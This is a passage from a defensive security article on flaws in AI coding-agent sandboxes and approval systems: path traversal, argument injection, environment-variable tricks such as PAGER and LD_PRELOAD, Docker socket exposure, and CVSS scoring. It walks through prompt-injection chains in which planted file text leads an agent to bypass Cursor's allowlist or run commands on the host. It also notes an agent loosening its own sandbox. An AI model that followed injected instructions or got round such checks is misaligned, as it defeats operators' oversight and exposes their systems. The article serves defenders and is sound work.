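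A path that uses `..` to leave `/sandbox` doesn't need a shell and contains no shell operators. Quoting the path or passing it in an argument list doesn't prevent this, because both leave the dots unchanged. The program has to work out the path's final location and refuse it if it lies outside `/sandbox`. It also has to account for symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other locations, because they can lead outside even when the path has no `..`.

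The traversal check does not stop injection either. The name `out;echo MARK` refers to a valid file directly inside `/sandbox`, so a program that checks only the location will accept it. The repaired version of llm-sandbox, 0.3.35, therefore both quotes command arguments and rejects destinations with traversal sequences.

Path traversal can lead to command execution indirectly, if the attacker uses it to overwrite a program or startup file that later runs. The flaw in llm-sandbox involved destination paths inside the container, so a misplaced file would normally stay there unless the path led into a bind mount.

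Path traversal can also occur when shells parse every command as intended. OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent, had a bug in the function that decides whether a shell command may run. OSV's *CVE-2026-35570* (2026) traces the bug to logic that returned too early when the sandbox approved commands automatically and the operator had set no explicit rule against them. This let commands reach files outside the permitted area. Better quoting would not have prevented this because the fault was in the permission check. The developers fixed it in version 0.5.1.

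### Names that begin with a dash

Argument injection can require only a dash at the start of the name, as in the earlier example of `cat --version`. The function that fixed OpenHands, `shlex.quote()`, returns `--version` unchanged because the text has no special meaning to a shell.

Git refuses to create a branch whose name begins with a dash. A service that takes the branch name from a web request cannot rely on this, because the text in the request may not name a real branch. If the service puts that text directly after `git checkout`, Git may read it as an option before checking whether the branch exists.

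In 2026, Amazon fixed a flaw of this kind in its software development kit for Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents. The kit's `install_packages()` function, which lets an agent add Python libraries to its sandbox, inserted the requested names into a command that began with `pip install`. Requesting a package called `--help` would make pip, Python's standard installer, print its instructions and install nothing.

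According to AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a crafted name could pass other options that make pip fetch packages from an outsider's server, or read files in the sandbox and expose their contents. Installing a Python package can run code that the package contains, so an outsider who controls the server may be able to run commands without using shell operators.

The function tried to block injection with a denylist. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports that it rejected five characters with special meanings in a shell. The dash was not on the list, and banning it everywhere would have broken ordinary use because many legitimate package names contain it. The list also missed some shell syntax, and Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs found that a name could still add a command.

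In version 1.6.1, released in April, Amazon replaced the denylist with a pattern for valid package names. The pattern was too loose in one place, and Garcia got shell syntax through it again. Amazon gave the new flaw its own bulletin, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), and fixed it in version 1.18.1 in July. That version quotes each name and applies a stricter pattern.

Quoting makes the shell treat a name as a single word, even if the pattern has another gap. The pattern is still necessary because pip treats `--help` as an option whether or not it was quoted in the shell. A pattern that requires names to start with a letter or digit rejects it.

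For developers who could not upgrade, Amazon's July bulletin advised against passing "untrusted or model-generated input" to the function. The advice is sound but hard to follow in an agent, where the model usually decides which libraries its code needs. For applications that must accept library names that vary, the bulletin recommends first checking the names against Python's strict naming rules.

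## How can an environment variable run code without any shell syntax?

Correct quoting stops a shell from parsing a value as a command, but the value can still determine which program runs or what that program does. An environment variable can do either, even if it contains only a directory name. In 2026, researchers disclosed many flaws of this kind in OpenClaw and one in the code editor Cursor. In most of them, an approval system checked the command but not the variables that changed its effect.

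### One name, two programs

When an agent asks to run `wc -l`, an approval system receives a name and an argument, but PATH determines which file the name refers to. Suppose the operator has permitted `wc`, which counts lines, and two directories contain a program called `wc`:

- `/usr/bin/wc` is the standard tool.
- `/workspace/tools/wc` is a script in the project the agent is working on. It prints `MARK`.

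If PATH is `/usr/bin:/workspace/tools`, the search stops at `/usr/bin` and the command counts lines. If someone reverses the order, the search stops at `/workspace/tools` and the same command prints `MARK`. Passing the command as an argument list doesn't prevent this, because a bare program name normally leads to the same search with or without a shell.

The result depends on what the approval system checks:

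| What the check requires | `/usr/bin` comes first | `/workspace/tools` comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted name | The standard `wc` runs | The script runs |
| A permitted name in any directory on PATH | The standard `wc` runs | The script runs |
| A permitted name in `/usr/bin` | The standard `wc` runs | The system refuses the command |

### OpenClaw's "safe" programs

OpenClaw's `tools.exec.safeBins` setting lists small text filters, such as `head` and `wc`, that may run on the host without individual approval. It applies in allowlist mode, where OpenClaw permits listed commands and refuses or asks about the rest. According to OSV's *GHSA-g75x-8qqm-2vxp* (2026), OpenClaw checked the program's name and the form of its arguments but not its directory. A hostile program could therefore pass the check if it had the same name as `jq`, a common tool for processing structured data.

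To exploit this, an attacker had to influence the gateway's PATH before the gateway started, or control its launch in some other way. This requires a lot of access, since someone who controls how a service starts can often replace the service itself. A developer could also create these conditions by accident, for instance by starting the gateway from a terminal where a project's setup script had added its own directory to PATH.

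The first fix, in version 2026.2.19, required the program to be in a trusted directory. OpenClaw trusted the system's default directories and every directory on PATH when the gateway started, so the check still depended on PATH, the value an attacker had to influence. GitLab's *GHSA-qhrr-grqp-6x2g* (2026) explains that a program with a permitted name still passed the check if it was in one of the directories taken from PATH.

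Version 2026.2.22 fixed that, but the built-in list still included `/opt/homebrew/bin` and `/usr/local/bin`. Package managers install programs in these directories, and on some computers ordinary users can write to them. Version 2026.2.24 reduced the list to `/bin` and `/usr/bin`, according to OSV's *GHSA-5gj7-jf77-q2q2* (2026). Operators who keep tools elsewhere now have to add those directories, which brings back some of the risk if other people can write to them.

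A program's presence in a trusted directory shows only that the intended file will run. OpenClaw's current *Exec approvals* documentation excludes `jq` from the safe programs wherever it is installed, because `jq` can read environment variables and load code from modules or startup files.

A new file can also appear earlier on PATH after someone has approved a command. OpenClaw now records which executable file each approved gateway command refers to and checks again just before launch. If the name now leads to a different file, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. It also compares the contents of files that could have changed in place.

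OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* reports a related flaw on macOS, where an allowlist entry for `echo` also matched `./echo`, a file in the current directory. A project could therefore supply its own `echo` without changing PATH or any other variable.

Orchestrators also run programs for their own maintenance, without a request from the model. OpenClaw used one such program to move files to the trash, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53865* (2026) reports that a PATH derived from the workspace could make OpenClaw run the wrong one. The workspace is the directory in which the agent works, and its contents may come from someone else's repository. A developer reviewing the agent's commands would not have noticed the substitution, because none of them mentioned the trash program. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.2, and the advisory appeared on 18 June.

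### Variables that change what a program does

Other variables leave the intended program in place and change its behaviour, usually through a documented feature. Git, for example, displays long output through a pager, a program that shows text one screen at a time. The variable `PAGER` can name the program to use. If its value is `date`, and no other Git setting takes precedence, this command in a terminal prints the current date instead of the list of branches:

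`git branch`

An approval system could confirm that `git` means `/usr/bin/git` and that `branch` is a harmless argument, and still miss the change. Many other tools have similar variables:

| Kind of variable | Example | Ordinary use | What a hostile value could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pager | `PAGER` | Choose how to display text | Start a different program |
| Compiler wrapper | `RUSTC_WRAPPER` | Speed up builds by reusing earlier results | Start a different program whenever the Rust compiler is needed |
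| Build flags | `MAKEFLAGS` | Set options for the build tool `make` | Change what the build runs |
| Package registry | `PIP_INDEX_URL` | Download Python packages from a company's server | Download packages from an outsider's server |
| Library loader | `LD_PRELOAD` | Load extra code into a program for debugging | Run an outsider's code inside a legitimate program |

The attacker's requirements depend on the variable. `PAGER` can name a program that is already on the computer. A library-loader variable needs a suitable library file, which a repository might contain. A registry variable takes effect only when someone installs a package, but the installation may then run the package's code.

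### How Cursor approved a command after its effect had changed

Cursor is a code editor that includes an AI agent. In its Auto-Run Mode, the agent can run commands on an allowlist without asking. Shell built-ins are commands that the shell carries out itself, such as `export`. The CVE Program's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-22708, reports that certain built-ins could run without approval even if they were not on the allowlist.

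Docker published an account of the flaw in August 2026, based on research by the security company Pillar Security. It attributes the bypass to a checker that looked for programs stored on disk, which built-ins are not. A harmless version of the attack goes like this:

1. The agent reads a project file that contains an outsider's instructions.
2. Following them, it runs `export PAGER=date`. Cursor doesn't ask the developer.
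3. The agent then requests `git branch`. Cursor asks, and the developer approves.
4. Git reads `PAGER` and starts `date`.

The approval prompt in step 3 shows the command accurately, and the developer has no reason to refuse it. If `git branch` is already on the allowlist, no prompt appears. Pillar found that the attack worked even with an empty allowlist, the strictest setting, because the checker never compared the built-in with the list.

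Docker mentions 2020 work by the security company Elttam on how environment variables can lead to code execution. At that time, an attacker generally needed access to the victim's computer and had to run each step. A coding agent reads text from outsiders and can carry out several steps in a row, so an attacker may now need only a file in a repository.

Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025. Cursor fixed it in version 2.3 by requiring approval for anything its parser cannot classify. The CVE record appeared on 14 January 2026, and CISA's assessment in it lists no known exploitation. Cursor's documentation now describes the allowlist as a best-effort measure that attackers may bypass.

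Pillar concluded that the industry should abandon such allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. Docker agrees, though it sells such environments. The flaw supports a narrower conclusion, that approving commands one at a time is unreliable if an earlier, unapproved command can change their environment. An allowlist may still prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, but it gives weak protection against an outsider who can influence several commands.

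### Gaps in OpenClaw's denylist

In OpenClaw, the agent can change variables without a shell built-in by including them in a tool call's `env` field. For commands on the host, OpenClaw filters these variables with a denylist, which blocks the variables it lists and permits all others. OSV's *GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc* (2026) explains that a gap in this list undermines approval because the approval covered the program and its arguments, but the process OpenClaw then started could still receive variables chosen by the caller.

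The developers extended the list repeatedly during 2026:

- Version 2026.3.7, released on 8 March, blocked `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`, which names the program Git uses for certain remote connections. It also blocked editor and pager variables and all names beginning with `GIT_CONFIG_` or `NPM_CONFIG_`.
- Version 2026.3.22 blocked several variables that redirect package managers, according to Averlon's *GHSA-j7p2-qcwm-94v4*.
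- Version 2026.3.28 added `GIT_TEMPLATE_DIR` and `AWS_CONFIG_FILE`. OSV's *CVE-2026-41332* (2026) reports that these could redirect approved Git and Amazon commands to an attacker's configuration.
- Version 2026.3.31 covered further variables for packages, registries, Docker, compilers and TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. GitLab's *GHSA-cg7q-fg22-4g98* (2026) appeared on 3 April, and the corresponding record, OSV's *CVE-2026-41369* (2026), on 27 April. A parallel advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9gp8-hjxr-6f34* (2026), added proxy settings and Git's own TLS settings.
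- Version 2026.4.8 closed two gaps, both disclosed on 9 April. One concerned `GIT_DIR`, which determines the repository data Git uses, and related variables, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-CM8V-2VH9-CXF3* (2026). The other, in GitLab's *GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw* (2026), concerned `MAKEFLAGS`, two compiler wrappers for Rust, and `HGRCPATH`, which selects configuration files for the version-control program Mercurial.
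- Version 2026.4.10 added variables that supply startup commands to the editor Vim and the programming language Lua, among others. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35634 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) dates this advisory to 17 April.
- Version 2026.5.26 covered variables that control Node.js, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53864* (2026), published on 16 June.
- Version 2026.6.6 added startup variables for rustup, which installs Rust's tools. This gap is the subject of OffSeq's *GHSA-q58p-x48c-c32c*.

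The developers addressed Git in four of these releases and compilers in two. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41373* reports that version 2026.3.31 restricted variables such as `CC`, which specify the compiler. Version 2026.4.8 blocked wrappers, which allow much the same substitution because a build tool starts the wrapper instead of the compiler.

The published version ranges are not always complete. For the `GIT_DIR` gap, CIRCL lists versions up to 2026.3.30 as affected and 2026.4.8 as patched, so the status of the releases between them is unclear. Operators would be safer treating those releases as affected too.

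Some flaws came from how OpenClaw applied its filter, not from names missing from the list. OSV's *GHSA-82g8-464f-2mv7* (2026) reports that OpenClaw copied variables from a skill's settings into its own environment without filtering them. OSV's *GHSA-39pp-xp36-q6mg* (2026) describes inconsistent filtering on the gateway, which OpenClaw corrected in version 2026.3.22.

Most of the attacks required a caller who could already run commands and set environment variables for those commands. With the Node.js gap, the malicious value could also come from a skill or from a `.env` file in the workspace, according to OSV. Developers store a project's variables in `.env` files, so a contributor to a repository might be able to supply one.

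### Why the denylist has no natural end

The operating system has no list of dangerous variables. Each program's developers decide which variables it reads and what those variables do, and a new version can add more. A complete denylist would have to cover every program that might run on the host, including ones the orchestrator's developers have never heard of.

OpenClaw blocked every variable whose name starts with `GIT_CONFIG_`. This rule covers many names at once, but not `GIT_DIR` or `GIT_TEMPLATE_DIR`. The same setting can also have two names. Cargo, Rust's build tool, accepts a compiler wrapper through either `RUSTC_WRAPPER` or `CARGO_BUILD_RUSTC_WRAPPER`, so blocking only one leaves the other available.

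Some variables can cause code to run even though that isn't their main purpose. `HOME` gives the location of a user's personal directory, where shells also look for startup files. GitLab's *GHSA-xgf2-vxv2-rrmg* (March 2026) reports that a caller could change `HOME` or `ZDOTDIR`, a similar variable for the shell zsh, to make a shell run an attacker's startup file before the approved command.

Projects can also define their own dangerous variables. If a build script runs whatever program `REPORT_TOOL` names, that variable is as dangerous as `PAGER` in that project. No general list of dangerous variables would include it, because it has no effect in other projects.

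Tests can confirm that OpenClaw blocks every name on its list, but not that the list is complete. The steady run of advisories is evidence that people were looking for gaps, but it gives little reason to think they have found them all.

### What an allowlist of variables would break

An allowlist accepts only known variable names, so there is no need to find every dangerous one. OpenClaw already uses one when a command on the host starts another shell with `-c`. In that case, it accepts only `TERM`, `LANG`, names beginning with `LC_`, `COLORTERM`, `NO_COLOR` and `FORCE_COLOR` from the caller. These control the terminal type, language and regional settings, and coloured output.

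With only those variables, many ordinary tasks would fail. A company's build may need `PIP_INDEX_URL` to find internal packages, `CC` to choose a compiler for another kind of processor, or a proxy setting to reach the internet. Tests often need project-specific variables, such as the address of a test database.

A denylist can also block legitimate uses. Agents often set `PAGER` to `cat` so that Git prints its output without waiting for a key press, but a rule against `PAGER` blocks this. OpenClaw now allows `PAGER` and `GIT_PAGER` only if the value is exactly `cat` or empty. It replaces `cat` with an empty value, which turns off Git's paging without making Git search `PATH` for `cat`.

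The orchestrator can avoid much of this conflict by treating variables differently depending on their source. An operator can configure the registry, proxy and compiler once, and every command can inherit those settings. The allowlist then applies only to variables from tool calls, repositories and skills. OpenClaw's March fix similarly blocked dangerous values from callers and left the trusted inherited environment unchanged.

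An allowlist seems the better default for such outside values. If it omits a necessary name, a build fails and the operator can decide whether to add it, whereas a dangerous name missing from a denylist goes unnoticed until someone exploits it. The advantage shrinks if operators tired of failed builds permit broad patterns such as `GIT_*`, which would let in many of the variables OpenClaw spent months blocking.

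An allowlist for the `env` field must also be paired with a check of the command itself, because a shell accepts variable assignments there too. For example, `PAGER=date git branch` sets the pager to `date` for that one command. OpenClaw therefore requires more than a match on its command allowlist to approve a command that begins with such an assignment.

### What carries over to containers

The Cursor flaw affected a desktop editor, where a hostile program ran with the developer's permissions. OpenClaw's `safeBins` flaws and denylist gaps affected commands run on the host, and its macOS flaw affected a paired device. CVE-2026-53865 appears to have affected the host too, since it involved the PATH of OpenClaw's own service. None of these flaws required a container, unlike CVE-2026-24763, in which a PATH value added shell commands inside OpenClaw's Docker sandbox.

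These mechanisms still work in a container, because Git, compilers and package managers read the same variables there. For example, OpenClaw still accepts a caller's PATH for sandboxed commands, so the caller can make `git` run a different program. Docker acknowledges that the Cursor attack would also run code inside Docker's sandboxes, though the code would not have direct access to the developer's home directory.

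How long a hostile value lasts depends on how the orchestrator starts commands. OpenClaw starts a new shell for each sandboxed command, so an `export` in one command doesn't affect the next. An agent that keeps one shell open would carry the change into later commands, as Cursor did.

A container confines these effects only if programs on the host don't use its variables. CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, let a library-loader variable from a container image affect a program running on the host.

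## When does an injected command reach the host?

An injected command can reach the host in three ways. The orchestrator may run it in a shell on the host, so it never enters a container. The container may have access to something that controls the host, such as the Docker service. Or a program on the host may act on a variable or file that the container supplies.

### The orchestrator injects into its own shell

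The project node-code-sandbox-mcp is a small server that lets an agent run JavaScript in disposable Docker containers. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server itself runs on the host because it has to create and remove the containers.

One of its tools stops a container that the agent no longer needs. According to GCVE's *GHSA-5W57-2CCQ-8W95* (2025), a copy of the project's advisory, this tool took a container identifier from the model's request and ran this line:

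```
execSync(`docker rm -f ${container_id}`);
```

`docker rm -f` removes a container, even a running one. `execSync` is a version of Node.js's `exec` that waits for the command to finish, and it also starts a shell. As in OpenClaw's PATH flaw, JavaScript inserts the value into the text before any shell reads it, but here the shell is on the host. If the identifier is `box;echo MARK`, that shell receives:

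`docker rm -f box;echo MARK`

It removes the container `box` and then prints `MARK` on the host, with the permissions of the server process. The second command never enters a container, so the attacker doesn't have to break out of one. Neither stricter container settings nor replacing the container with a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel) would have helped.

The server normally supplies the identifier when it creates the container, but the model has to repeat it in later requests and can write any text in that field. Prompt injection lets an outsider choose the text:

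1. A user asks the agent to read a file that contains an outsider's instructions.
2. The agent's code reads the file inside the container, and the output returns to the model.
3. The model follows the instructions and asks the server to stop a container whose supposed identifier contains shell syntax.
4. The server pastes the identifier into its command, and the host's shell runs the result.

In step 2, the container confines the code that reads the file, but the file's text has to leave the container for the agent to be useful. The person who reported the flaw notes that text from a website or an installed package could have the same effect.

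A user who approves each tool call might notice the strange identifier in step 3. With automatic approval on, nobody sees it before the command runs. The result can also mislead anyone who checks afterwards. In the reporter's test, the server returned an error because Docker had received no container to remove, but the injected command had already run.

The flaw affected every version before 1.3.0, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-53372* (2025), the official record, published on 8 July 2025. The advisory warned that the line above was only one example and that similar code might exist elsewhere in the project. The repair therefore covered more than the tool for stopping containers. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53372* reports that the developers replaced every use of `exec` and `execSync` with `execFile` and `execFileSync`, which take an argument list. The host now starts Docker with these items:

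`["docker", "rm", "-f", "box;echo MARK"]`

Docker looks for a container with that odd name and doesn't find one.

The developers also added two functions, `sanitizeContainerId` and `sanitizeShellCommand`, that check or clean values. Checking the identifier is worthwhile even without a shell, because Docker could read a value that begins with a dash as an option. A strict check is easy because Docker's container names start with a letter or digit and otherwise contain only letters, digits, underscores, dots and dashes. Shell commands have no such fixed form, so cleaning them will probably either break useful commands or miss some hostile ones.

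### The container has too much access

An orchestrator can pass every value to Docker in an argument list and still expose the host. OpenClaw did this when it created its sandbox containers. Suwansathit and colleagues found that it copied settings from its configuration into the arguments of `docker create` without checking them. Four of these settings could weaken or remove the container's isolation:

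| Setting | Ordinary use | Dangerous value |
|---|---|---|
| `binds` | Make a project directory visible in the container | A system directory or the Docker socket |
| `network` | Give the container a separate network or none | `host`, which makes it share the host's network |
| `seccompProfile` | Limit what programs can ask the kernel to do | `unconfined`, which removes the limit |
| `apparmorProfile` | Limit which files and system functions programs can use | `unconfined`, which removes the limit |

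These settings determine what a command can reach once it is running in the container, whether the model wrote it or an outsider injected it through a flaw such as the one in OpenClaw's handling of PATH.

According to OSV's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026), exploiting the missing checks required an attacker to influence the sandbox's configuration or an operator to paste in settings from an untrusted source. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three ways an attacker might influence the configuration: through a malicious plugin, an altered configuration file, or an agent session that can write to the configuration. The agent session is the most worrying, because a manipulated agent could loosen its own sandbox.

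### Why the Docker socket gives control of the host

Any program that can connect to the Docker socket can send the Docker service the same requests as the `docker` command. If an operator mounts the socket in a container, an injected command there can make the service start a second container with full access to the host's files, a risk that Docker warns about. The first container's settings don't prevent this, even if they block network access and grant very few permissions, because the service applies the settings in the attacker's request.

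Programs in the container can still connect to the Docker socket and send requests when it is mounted as read-only. The read-only mount only stops them from deleting or replacing the socket file. Docker's rootless mode limits the damage by running the service under an ordinary user account, so the attacker gets that user's access instead of root's. On a developer's computer, this may still include source code and login keys.

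Operators may mount the socket so that an agent can build a container image, or start a database in another container to test its code.

### OpenClaw's repair and its limits

OpenClaw began refusing such settings in version 2026.2.15, through commit 887b209, *fix(security): harden sandbox docker config validation*. The advisory followed on 18 February 2026, and OSV lists the flaw as *CVE-2026-27002*.

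The commit added 691 lines and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenClaw had enforced no isolation itself and had relied entirely on Docker's defaults. They are right that the old function checked nothing, but the repair is smaller than the line count suggests. The new module that does the checking has 208 lines, and at least 300 of the other added lines are tests.

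For each bind mount, the module does the following:

1. It takes the host path, which is the text before the first colon, and refuses it unless it starts with a slash.
2. It simplifies the path, so that `/home/user/../../etc` becomes `/etc`.
3. It compares the result with a denylist. It refuses a path that is on the list, lies inside a listed directory or contains a listed path. For example, `/run` is not on the list, but mounting it would expose the Docker socket inside it.
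4. If the path exists, the module follows any symbolic links and repeats the comparison with the real location.

The denylist contains `/etc`, `/proc`, `/sys`, `/dev`, `/root`, `/boot`, the usual locations of the Docker socket, and the macOS equivalents of some of these. OpenClaw also refuses the `host` network and the value `unconfined` for either security profile. It checks these three settings when it reads the configuration and again when it creates a container. A separate security audit warns operators about dangerous values.

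Because OpenClaw checks mounts only when it creates a container, upgrading may not remove a dangerous mount from an existing container. Operators who mounted the socket would be safer if they also deleted the old container.

A comment in the code says that the developers regard the local configuration as trusted and want to protect against operators' mistakes and injected settings. This helps explain why they chose a denylist, which leaves operators free to mount most other directories. It also leaves several gaps:

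- The developers deliberately allowed project directories under `/home`, but the check can't distinguish a project from a whole home directory. It therefore also accepts `/home/user`, which may contain login keys and the startup files of the user's shell.
- The check recognises the Docker socket by its location, so it can miss a service that an administrator has set up to use a different one.
- It refuses the security profile `unconfined` but accepts a custom seccomp profile without reading it. A custom profile that permits everything would pass.

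GitLab's *CVE-2026-32038* (2026) reports that OpenClaw 2026.2.23 blocked the `host` network but accepted a setting that joined the sandbox to another container's network. A command in the sandbox could then reach services meant only for that container. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25135* (2026), OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.24, available by 25 February. The advisory recommends a strict allowlist of safe network modes.

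The other gap was in the handling of symbolic links. If `/home/user/link` led to `/etc`, the module followed the link and refused the path. But if the last part of the path did not exist yet, as in `/home/user/link/new`, the module skipped step 4 and checked only the harmless-looking path under `/home`. GitLab's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026) lists versions up to 2026.2.23 as affected. By then OpenClaw also had an allowlist of parent directories, but the same kind of path could bypass it, so an allowlist is no safer than a denylist if the program compares the wrong path.

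Agents other than OpenClaw also have excess access. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source agents for automated security testing and reached the host through 10 of them. Three had no sandbox, and the others' containers often had more permissions than their work required. Security testing needs unusual network access, so these results may overstate the problem among ordinary coding agents.

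### A program on the host trusts what the container supplies

CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use the host's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Exploiting it required neither a host shell that parsed hostile text nor a dangerous bind mount.

The toolkit prepares containers using hooks, which are programs that the container software starts at fixed points in a container's life. Wiz, whose researchers discovered the flaw, reports in *NVIDIAScape* that one of these hooks ran on the host with high privileges while the container was being created. By default, hooks of this type inherit environment variables from the container's image.

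The author of an image normally sets variables for the programs that will run inside the container. The hook carried them across the boundary:

1. An attacker creates an image that sets a library-loader variable.
2. Someone starts a container from this image on a host with an affected version of the toolkit.
3. The hook starts on the host and inherits the variable.
4. The system loads the attacker's code into the hook, where it runs as root.

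Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on environment variables before the hook starts. OpenClaw had a similar flaw that let callers set dangerous variables for approved commands. In NVIDIA's case, the variables reached a program that helps build the container, so the container's isolation offered no protection.

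The hook runs only when the container software creates a container, so a command injected into a running container can't exploit the flaw through that container's own variables. The attacker has to supply an image or change one that someone will use later. A coding agent could give the attacker this opportunity if it builds its container from instructions in an outsider's repository.

According to Wiz, the most exposed systems are cloud services that run customers' own images on shared computers. One customer could take control of the host and reach other customers' data and models. An attack doesn't require the host to be reachable from the internet, so Wiz recommends patching hosts that run public or untrusted images first.

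NVIDIA's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10, or critical, and marks its "scope" as changed because the harm extends beyond the vulnerable component. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* gives the same score but rates the flaw only "important", because an attacker needs local access and some privileges in a container. Those requirements are a real obstacle at a company that runs only its own images, but an ordinary customer account may be enough to meet them on a shared cloud service.

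Wiz demonstrated the flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* lists the fixed versions as toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1, which installs the toolkit on groups of servers. Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as affected, probably by mistake, since the range in NVIDIA's record ends at 25.3.0. Administrators who could not upgrade could disable the hook. CISA's assessment in the record lists no known exploitation.

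Files can cross the boundary in a similar way. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports Pillar Security's findings on the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case the agent stayed within its sandbox and wrote something, often an ordinary project file, that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe.

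### When an injection stays in the container

An injected command stays in the container only if all of these conditions hold:

- Every shell that parses the hostile value is inside the container. This applies to all the commands the orchestrator builds, including those that copy files, read logs or remove old containers.
- The container cannot control the Docker service. Leaving out the socket may not be enough, because an administrator can also set up Docker to accept requests over a network. Docker warns that containers may still reach that address when a firewall blocks other computers.
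- The container has no permissions that let it take over the host in another way. By default, Docker withholds many of root's powers, such as loading new code into the kernel, even from programs that run as root in the container. Privileged mode removes most of these limits. Sharing the host's network is also risky if a service there accepts commands without a password.
- Programs on the host don't run or load anything the container can change. A project directory that the agent can write to may break this condition if a code editor on the host opens the same files.
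- The kernel and the container software have no flaw that the command can exploit. Docker acknowledges that its default permissions and mounts may isolate a container incompletely, either alone or in combination with a kernel flaw. It can map root in the container to an ordinary user on the host, which reduces the harm from an escape, but operators have to turn this on.

An operator can check most of these conditions by reading the orchestrator's code and the container's settings. This won't reveal unknown kernel flaws, so for those the operator can only install updates promptly and limit what an escaped command could access on the host.

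## How severe are these flaws if the user may already run commands?

CVE-2026-24763 let an authenticated OpenClaw user run commands inside a container, where OpenClaw would often have run that user's commands anyway. Its official severity score of 8.8 out of 10 suits an attacker who could set the PATH environment variable but not choose a command. For a user who could do both, the same scoring rules give a much lower score, sometimes zero.

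### How CVSS 3.1 arrives at 8.8

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, turns eight judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, the nonprofit organisation that maintains the standard, calls these judgements base metrics and gives most of their values a fixed number. MITRE's record for CVE-2026-24763 lists them in a line called a vector, in which `AV:N`, for example, means that the attack works over a network. The values for this flaw are:

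| Metric | What it describes | Value for this flaw | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | Low | 0.62 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None | 0.85 |
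| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information the attacker can read | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can change | High | 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can stop the system working | High | 0.56 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. The impact part combines the last three numbers: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915. Multiplying by 6.42 gives 5.87.
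2. The exploitability part multiplies the first four: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84.
3. The sum is 8.71. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 8.8.

FIRST calls scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores from 9.0 "critical".

If an assessor changes only the scope, from `S:U` to `S:C`, the score becomes 9.9. Low privileges then count as 0.68 instead of 0.62, which raises exploitability to 3.11. A different formula gives the impact:

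7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)<sup>15</sup> = 6.05

CVSS adds the two parts, multiplies the sum by 1.08 to get 9.89, and rounds up to 9.9. Changing one letter in the vector therefore moves this flaw from high to critical.

The constants have no physical meaning. FIRST's committee adjusted them until the results roughly matched experts' judgements of real flaws. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a draft from the US standards institute that runs NVD, tested how closely they match. Scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most, from the nearest scoring system that fully agreed with the experts. When two assessors' scores for one flaw differ by more than two points, the difference comes from the judgements they entered, not from the formula.

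### Four possible scores for OpenHands

Assessors differed on the severity of CVE-2026-33718, the OpenHands flaw in which a file path was interpreted as shell syntax. GCVE (2026) lists a score of 7.6 from GitHub, which issued the CVE number, and 9.9 from NVD. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28181* (2026) gives the same vector as NVD.

All three treat the attack as equally easy: it works over a network, with an ordinary account and without anyone else's help. They differ on scope and on two of the three impacts. Changing these separately shows how much each contributes:

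| Scope | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Score | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | High | Low | Low | 7.6 | GitHub |
| Unchanged | High | High | High | 8.8 | Nobody (calculated here for comparison) |
| Changed | High | Low | Low | 9.1 | Nobody (calculated here for comparison) |
| Changed | High | High | High | 9.9 | NVD, Positive Technologies |

The severity score for CVE-2026-33718 depends on the database. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33718* lists 7.6, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-106* (2026) lists 9.9. A company that patches critical flaws within days and high-severity ones within a month would set a different deadline for the same bug depending on which database it checked.

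GitHub's low rating for integrity seems inconsistent with its own advisory. According to OSV's copy, an attacker could run commands as root in the container and write arbitrary files. FIRST reserves "low" for cases where the attacker has little control over the changes or can make only limited ones. An attacker with root access could also stop the container's programs, so a low rating for availability seems wrong too.

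GitHub may have lowered these ratings because users could already make the agent run commands. If so, it should have lowered the confidentiality rating too, since a user who can run commands in a container can usually read its files. NVD's impact ratings fit the advisory better than GitHub's, but its decision to mark the scope as changed is harder to defend.

### What counts as a boundary for a container

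FIRST defines scope in terms of a security authority, such as an operating system or a sandbox, that controls which users and programs may access which resources. The scope changes when a flaw in a component under one authority harms something under another.

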